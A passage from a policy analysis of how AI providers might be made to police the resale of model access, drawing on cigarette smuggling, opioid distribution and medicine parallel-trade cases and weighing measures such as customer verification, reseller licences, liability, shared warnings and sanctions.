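Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, has linked resale to actual attacks. It published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) on 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributed their greater speed and lower cost largely to widely available hacking software, originally created so that organisations could test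 their own defences, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

This is good evidence that some attackers use resold access, but the NCSC didn't estimate how many do so and how many use open models. It also said that the tools gave attackers no capability they would otherwise lack, and that basic security measures could prevent nearly everything it had seen. Martin's account of the warning doesn't discuss restricted models or vetted customers.

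Open models may also limit how much harm policing can prevent. Suppose an attacker would do $100,000 of damage with a model he reaches through a relay, and $80,000 with an open model. Closing the relay then prevents only $20,000 of damage. Policing prevents more harm when no open model can match the resold capability, which is more likely for a restricted model than for an ordinary one.

There seems to be no public case of a vetted customer selling restricted access for cyber or biological work. This is only weak evidence that such sales don't happen, because the buyer and seller both have reason to keep quiet and the provider sees only the account of a customer it trusts. If providers notice one such sale in ten, there is a 35% chance that they would notice none of ten sales.

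## What would give a provider reason to police resale that harms others?

Companies in older industries have also sold goods to customers who passed them on to people who weren't supposed to have them. Cigarette makers and US distributors of opioid painkillers earned money from such sales, while European drug makers lost money on them. If sellers police resale according to what they gain or lose from it, the European drug makers should have tried hardest to stop it.

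### Cigarettes

A cigarette maker is paid when it sells to a wholesaler. If someone further down the chain smuggles the cigarettes into another country without paying tax, the maker keeps that money and may even sell more, because untaxed cigarettes are cheaper.

*Progress in combating cigarette smuggling* reports that by 1998 European officials believed manufacturers were selling to traders who supplied the black market. In 1992 Italy had banned Marlboro because it suspected the brand's owner, Philip Morris, of complicity in smuggling. It then lifted the ban for lack of evidence and tried cooperation instead, signing a memorandum with the company. Estimated sales of smuggled cigarettes in Italy rose from 8.4 million kilograms in 1992 to 17 million in 1998.

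The European Community sued in New York in November 2000 without being sure of winning. A similar Canadian case had failed five months earlier because American courts don't collect other countries' taxes, according to the timeline in *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*. In July 2004 the European Commission (2004) announced a settlement under which Philip Morris would pay about $1.25 billion over twelve years. The *Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement and General Release* (2004) also required the company to follow compliance procedures for its sales and distribution.

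Three other cigarette makers later signed similar agreements. According to Medical Xpress (2015), the companies owed fixed annual sums, plus a payment equal to the evaded tax whenever officials seized more than 50,000 of their cigarettes in one haul. The annual sums didn't depend on how many packs reached smugglers, so they gave the companies no reason to prevent the next diverted sale. Tobacco Reporter's *Call for end to agreements on EU illegal trade* adds that the seizure payment applied only to genuine cigarettes and rose to as much as five times the tax if officials seized a very large number of a company's cigarettes in a year.

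Whether a penalty deters a cigarette maker from supplying smugglers can depend on how many seized packs it covers, as a made-up example shows. The EU's anti-fraud office puts the tax on ten million cigarettes at about €2 million, or €4 a pack. Suppose a maker earns 30 cents on each pack and customs officers seize one smuggled pack in ten. If the maker owes the tax on every seized pack, each smuggled pack costs it 40 cents on average, so it loses money by supplying smugglers. If it owes the tax on only one seized pack in ten, the average cost is 4 cents and supplying them is still profitable.

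In practice, few seizures led to payments. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* found that the companies paid an average of €8.3 million a year between 2004 and 2012, or 0.08% of the estimated €10 billion that smuggling cost the EU each year. In 2012 the payments covered about 20 million of the 3.8 billion cigarettes seized.

The study concludes that the payments were an inadequate deterrent. But the €10 billion includes losses from counterfeits and from brands that these companies didn't make, and payments would also be small if the companies had stopped supplying smugglers. EUobserver reports that an assessment of the Philip Morris agreement found that the company's contraband fell by around 85%, though it couldn't establish that the agreement caused the drop. The company also had reason to fear another lawsuit, however little it paid for seizures.

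An AI version of this scheme would be harder to run. A customs officer can count cigarettes and read the brand on the packet, and the lost tax is a known amount. But a model's output usually doesn't show which account it came through, and there is no published rate for the harm an exploit causes.

### Opioids

Since the 1970s, US law has required distributors of controlled drugs to run a system that detects suspicious orders and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Suspicious orders are those that are unusually large, are unusually frequent or depart from the usual pattern.

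But distributors earned more by shipping more pills, and a distributor that refused a pharmacy's opioid orders risked losing the pharmacy's orders for every other medicine. In Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people, one pharmacy received nearly nine million hydrocodone pills in two years.

The early penalties were small. McKesson, one of the three largest drug distributors, paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders. In 2017 it paid $150 million, less than 0.1% of its annual revenue, to settle similar claims. The Justice Department said that between the two settlements McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances at one Colorado warehouse and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

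In 2022 the three distributors settled with state and local governments for up to $21 billion over 18 years. They also agreed to stop shipping suspicious orders and to keep sales staff out of deciding which orders are suspicious. To prevent pharmacies from hiding excessive orders by splitting them among distributors, they agreed to pool their shipment data through an independent clearing house. The effect of the larger penalty is hard to judge because opioid prescribing had already fallen by almost half between its peak in 2012 and 2020.

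The distributors' duty closely resembles a duty on AI providers to report suspicious accounts, and it had little effect while violations cost so little. AI providers would be harder to supervise, though. The government had its own records of opioid shipments and could compare them with a town's population. No public authority has such records for tokens, and an attacker's $500 of spending through a security firm's account is harder to notice than nine million pills.

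### Medicines

European governments influence medicine prices, so the same drug can be much cheaper in one EU country than in another. EU law generally allows wholesalers to buy it where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive.

Between 1989 and 1993, Bayer's heart drug Adalat cost about 40% less in France and Spain than in Britain. Wholesalers in both countries exported it to Britain, and Bayer told the European courts that its British sales had fallen by almost half. Bayer responded by refusing to fill the wholesalers' growing orders.

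Suppose a box sold for £100 in Britain and £60 in Spain. Each Spanish box that replaced a British sale would cost Bayer £40, however much the drug cost to make. Bayer thought such losses worth a legal fight. The European Commission fined it 3 million ecus (the euro's predecessor) in 1996, and Bayer kept litigating until it won the final appeal in 2004.

The exported pills were genuine, and British buyers benefited from lower prices. So Bayer policed resale that did little harm to outsiders, while the cigarette makers and opioid distributors did little about very harmful resale until governments made it expensive for them.

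The three cases fit the policing model described earlier, but they are too few to establish a rule, and two of them are famous because the companies policed so little. The Bayer case also resembles the fight against cheap relays, except that Bayer could estimate how much Adalat Spain needed, while a provider has no comparable way to know how many tokens an honest software firm will use.

### What each measure would change

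Governments and researchers have proposed several ways to make providers police resale, or to make policing it easier. The table includes some measures that nobody has yet adopted for AI.

| Measure | Main effect in the policing model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to verify customers and their users | Raises the expected penalty for ignoring resale | Collects identity data from harmless people |
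| Licences for resellers | Cuts the cost of spotting unauthorised ones | Burdens small app makers |
| Liability for harm | Raises the expected penalty | Providers turn away customers who merely look risky |
| Surrender of rule-breakers' revenue | Lowers the margin | Can make it costly to look for violations |
| Regular disclosure of that revenue | Raises the expected cost to reputation | Flatters companies that don't look |
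| Shared warnings | Cuts the cost of policing | One company's mistake spreads to the others |
| Action against resellers | Cuts the cost of policing | Resellers can reappear under new names |
| Pricing that makes sharing pointless | Reduces resale, but also the provider's reason to police what remains | Heavy subscribers pay more |

### Checking customers and their users

A duty to verify customers would probably matter most for companies that sell access to models they didn't develop. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by an American security think tank, notes that when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. Amazon promises customers that it won't share their inputs and outputs with model developers.

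Amazon also has less to lose from distillation than Anthropic, because it can sell whichever models are popular. The large cloud companies already offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which give developers one connection to many companies' models, have even less reason to investigate, because their revenue grows with the number of requests they process. In the policing model's terms, these companies earn the margin on sales that cost another company its rent.

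American law doesn't yet fill this gap. A second CNAS article, from June 2026, says cloud providers have no binding obligation to verify their customers. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* advises companies to expect more customer checks and paperwork for each transaction if the bill becomes law.

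Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November and restricts remote access to chips. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The threshold corresponds to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than a programmer who buys Claude tokens through a relay would use, so the rule is aimed at companies that rent whole clusters. It also abolished the export category for the weights of advanced AI models.

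It isn't clear whether existing export law covers access to a model. CNAS wrote on 2 June that Commerce didn't treat answers delivered through an API as a controlled item. Ten days later Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) considers the legal authority for the order plausible. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog disagrees, arguing that neither the statute nor the regulations establish that giving someone access is an export. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the order referred to sending or taking the model out of the country, which may not cover a user abroad who receives only the model's answers.

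A rule based on users' identity can also block far more people than it targets. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably tell foreign nationals from Americans.

Less drastic checks make mistakes too. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to resellers, and a check catches 90% of resellers but also flags 1% of everybody else. It will flag 9,000 resellers and 99,900 innocent customers, so about eleven of every twelve flagged accounts will be innocent. Reviewing them by hand reduces the damage but costs money, and small firms can least afford it. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year takes 0.004% of revenue at a provider with $50 billion in revenue, but 20% at a routing service with $10 million.

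Verifying the customer's own users is more intrusive. A company that offers an AI tutor would have to collect identity documents from schoolchildren's families or find a provider that doesn't require them. A duty limited to restricted models would avoid most of this, because a security firm, for example, can reasonably give the provider a list of the twenty employees who use its account.

The EU's AI Act is more general. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but not to identify their customers' customers. The accompanying code of practice lists restricting access to vetted users as an example of how to reduce those risks. The maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion, which is large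 enough to matter if the Commission shows that it will fine providers for poor vetting.

### Licensing resellers

A licensing system would let providers sell openly to resellers that keep records and check their own customers. It would make policing easier because providers would no longer have to work out whether an unlicensed reseller was legitimate.

Like the bank charters discussed earlier, a licence also gives its holder something to lose. Suppose a licensed reseller expects to earn $200,000 a year indefinitely, which is worth $4 million today at a 5% interest rate. An unvetted buyer offers it $50,000 for access to a restricted model. If accepting carries a 10% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $400,000, so the reseller should refuse. An unlicensed relay doesn't face this loss, because it can reopen next week under another name.

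China has something close to this system for its own market. Companies must register public-facing products that call an approved model through an API. But relays that sell Claude can't register, however careful they are, because Anthropic's models haven't gone through Chinese approval. The main American bills on distillation wouldn't create a reseller licence.

It is hard to decide who should need a licence. Counting every app that passes questions to a model as a reseller would require thousands of small developers to get one. If the rule covers only businesses that sell unmodified access, a relay can avoid the rule by adding a logo and a few instructions and calling itself an app. The rule might work better if it depended on the capability being resold, since few small developers need a model with its cybersecurity safeguards removed.

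### Liability and surrendered revenue

Liability could give a provider good reason to look for the attacker who spends $500 through a vetted customer's account and earns the provider about $360. Suppose he causes $1 million of damage, and there is a 1% chance that the victims trace it to the account and make the provider pay. The provider then expects to lose $10,000, far more than it earns from him. If the chance is 0.01%, it expects to lose only $100 and still profits from him.

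So raising the chance of tracing an attack matters as much as raising the damages. A regulator could, for example, use a false name to try to buy restricted access from vetted customers. Providers could also keep logs long enough for investigators to use them, but those logs would hold a lot of sensitive information about honest customers.

Existing law gives providers little reason to police harmful resale. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software sold from 9 December 2026, but an injured person still has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury. California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, such as failing to report a serious safety incident. Anthropic earned $1 million about every eleven minutes in the second quarter. McKesson's history suggests that a large company can treat such fines as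 a cost of doing business.

Another approach, modeled on the cigarette agreements, is to set in advance what a provider must pay for each confirmed leak of restricted access. Victims wouldn't have to prove how much the leak had harmed them. But if only large leaks counted, as only large seizures did under the cigarette agreements, resellers and providers would both have reason to keep each leak small.

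A government could also take away the revenue that providers earn from rule-breakers. The provider makes no effort to stop the reseller in the earlier case where he still pays a $2 million margin, the rent has gone and the expected penalty is $1 million. Its best effort would rise from 0 to 0.05 if it had to give up the margin, and to 0.1 if it had to hand over the whole payment, including the $1 million that covered computing.

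These improvements are small, and trivial in the case of the attacker above. If the provider had to surrender the $500 he paid, its $360 profit would become a loss of about $140, and avoiding that loss would cover little of an investigator's time. Surrendering revenue would matter more for large accounts, such as a Chinese-owned company that pays full price. It could affect a good part of the 5% to 7% of revenue that Anthropic attributed to rule-breakers, but it would do little about the most dangerous ones.

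Making a provider hand over any rule-breaking revenue it finds could also discourage it from looking. Suppose a provider would find $10 million if it looked. Looking would then cost it $10 million. If it doesn't look, and the government has a 20% chance of finding the money, the provider expects to lose only $2 million. The government could fix this by charging five times the revenue when the government finds the violation first, and by letting a provider that reports promptly keep enough to cover its computing and investigation costs.

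### Publishing the figures

Regular disclosure would cost a large provider little, since Anthropic has already produced an estimate for its prospectus. Disclosure would raise the expected penalty only if investors or customers reacted badly to the estimate. Some investors might welcome a high estimate if they expected the revenue to continue.

Reporting a single percentage also gives providers a reason not to search thoroughly, because one that finds nothing reports zero and looks better than one that searches thoroughly and reports 7%. It would help if providers also published how many accounts they examined and how they chose them, and reported resale separately from fraud and from use by companies with forbidden owners. An outside auditor could check a random sample.

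Leaving the counting to the industry is risky. *Tobacco industry's elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system*, for example, describes how cigarette companies sought influence over the system that was supposed to track their own products.

### Shared warnings

A distiller can spread requests over several companies so that none of them sees the whole campaign. Suppose each company investigates when it receives more than 10,000 similar requests in a day. A distiller who splits 24,000 daily requests equally among OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon sends each only 8,000, so this rule triggers no investigation.

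CNAS proposes that these companies share warning signs. They could exchange hashes, short codes calculated from a text, to check whether they had received the same prompt without revealing it to each other. Technology companies already share hashes of terrorist videos. CNAS suggests building on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but notes that xAI didn't belong to it in June 2026. CNAS would also admit routing services, which have reason to cooperate because they depend on access to American models.

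American companies hesitate to share information with competitors, partly because doing so may break antitrust law and partly because the Stored Communications Act limits what they can disclose about customers. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance that such sharing is lawful, as they did in 2014 for cybersecurity threats. It also wants the National Security Agency to tell companies who is behind suspicious accounts.

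This is probably the least expensive way to improve detection, and the opioid distributors' clearing house uses the same idea. But an ordinary hash changes completely when one word of the prompt changes, so a distiller who varies the wording would evade the simplest version. Companies would also have nothing to match if a single attacker used one vetted account.

Sharing also spreads each provider's mistakes to the others. If five providers each wrongly flag a different 1% of customers, and all five ban anyone flagged by any of them, 5% of customers lose access to all five. CNAS would exclude personal information about legitimate users, but innocent people also need a way to find out why they are on a shared list and get off it.

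### Action against the resellers

Governments can also pursue resellers directly. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argued in *Lawfare* in November 2026 that the resellers' business is illegal and that the US government already has the tools to act against them. CNAS lists several. The Commerce Department could put resellers on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to them. The president could declare an emergency and forbid Americans to sell AI services to named firms. The Treasury could warn banks about payments to relays, and prosecutors could bring charges over stolen credentials.

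Just Security recommends using such powers in stages, so that a company has a reason to change its behaviour before the next penalty. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that listing a firm also deters chip sellers and cloud companies from dealing with it.

Two bills would support this approach. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would have the government identify foreign firms that distil American models or sell fraudulent accounts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to a later IAPS analysis. In August, senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act, which would publicly name foreign extractors and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to Senator Bill Hagerty's office. Both bills lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before the next one convenes in January 2027.

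Neither bill gives providers much more reason to police their own customers. Under the House bill as introduced, even taking part in the government's consultation is voluntary. The bill's definition of a fraudulent account provider covers only foreign entities that help firms in places such as China and Russia evade a model's location restrictions. It would not cover an American security company that rents its vetted account to a criminal in Ohio.

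The same bill may also be too broad because it counts unauthorised distillation by any foreign person. A Dutch academic who trained a small model on Claude's answers, in breach of Anthropic's terms, could fall within its definition of an "entity of concern". Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but wants changes so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The bill already protects services that help people in restricted countries reach the internet for free expression.

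Sanctions also work slowly against businesses that are easy to restart. One relay, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary expenses. A Commerce rule would extend restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed firm, but it is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, a listed reseller could keep operating through a subsidiary.

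Companies sometimes take harmful resellers to court themselves. In December 2024 Microsoft sued the operators of a relay that sold access through stolen Azure credentials. Buyers used that access to make fake sexual images of real people. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to sue, because the relay was stealing from Microsoft's customers. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a provider would do about a harmful reseller that paid its bills.

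### Removing the discount

A provider can make shared subscriptions unattractive by capping usage, without identifying anyone. In the earlier example, five people used 100 million tokens a month through one $200 plan. At the list price of $14.40 per million, $200 buys about 14 million tokens. If the plan were capped at that amount, the five would save nothing by sharing it, but a heavy individual user would also get no discount.

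As a compromise, the provider could limit the plan to 40 million tokens, which cost $160 to compute. It would no longer lose money on a fully used plan, and the five could still share one for less than the list price. Free credits need a different remedy, such as releasing them gradually or only after a customer's first payment.

Better pricing would probably close many of the cheapest relays, including some that attackers use, but it would remove one of the provider's reasons to look for the rest. In the policing model's example of a reseller who costs the provider money, the provider's best policing effort would fall from 0.15 to 0.05 if it broke even on that reseller. Pricing therefore works best alongside a measure that raises the penalty for harmful resale, especially where the reseller pays in full.

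### Where blocked users go

When genuine cigarette brands became harder to get, smugglers switched to other cigarettes. Alvarez & Marsal's *Causes and Control of Illicit Tobacco* cites the EU's anti-fraud office, which reported in 2017 that more than 90% of the cigarettes it had helped seize over two years were "cheap whites", brands with no connection to the major companies. Brussels Signal's *Strict anti-tobacco legislation has backfired, KPMG study indicates* (2025) puts illicit consumption in the EU at 38.9 billion cigarettes in 2024, including 15.3 billion counterfeits. The total was the highest since 2015. Philip Morris commissioned the KPMG study and has an interest in blaming taxes and regulation, but the anti-fraud office's seizures also show the shift away from smuggled genuine brands. Many Americans who lost their supply of prescription opioids likewise turned to heroin and then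 to illicit fentanyl.

For AI, the obvious substitutes are open-weight models. A programmer in Shanghai who loses access to Claude can run DeepSeek or Qwen instead. She gets somewhat worse results, Anthropic may lose a future customer, and cutting her off prevents little harm. If an attacker makes the same switch, the provider can no longer see what he is doing, so nobody can block his questions or notice what he is planning. Stricter policing of ordinary models could therefore harm safety somewhat, as well as privacy.

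Restricted models are harder to replace. They also have far fewer users, so strict checks on these vetted customers would inconvenience few people. Checking each of the 3,000 employees in the earlier example at $50 a person would cost $150,000, while even a $1 check on 300 million ordinary users would cost $300 million.
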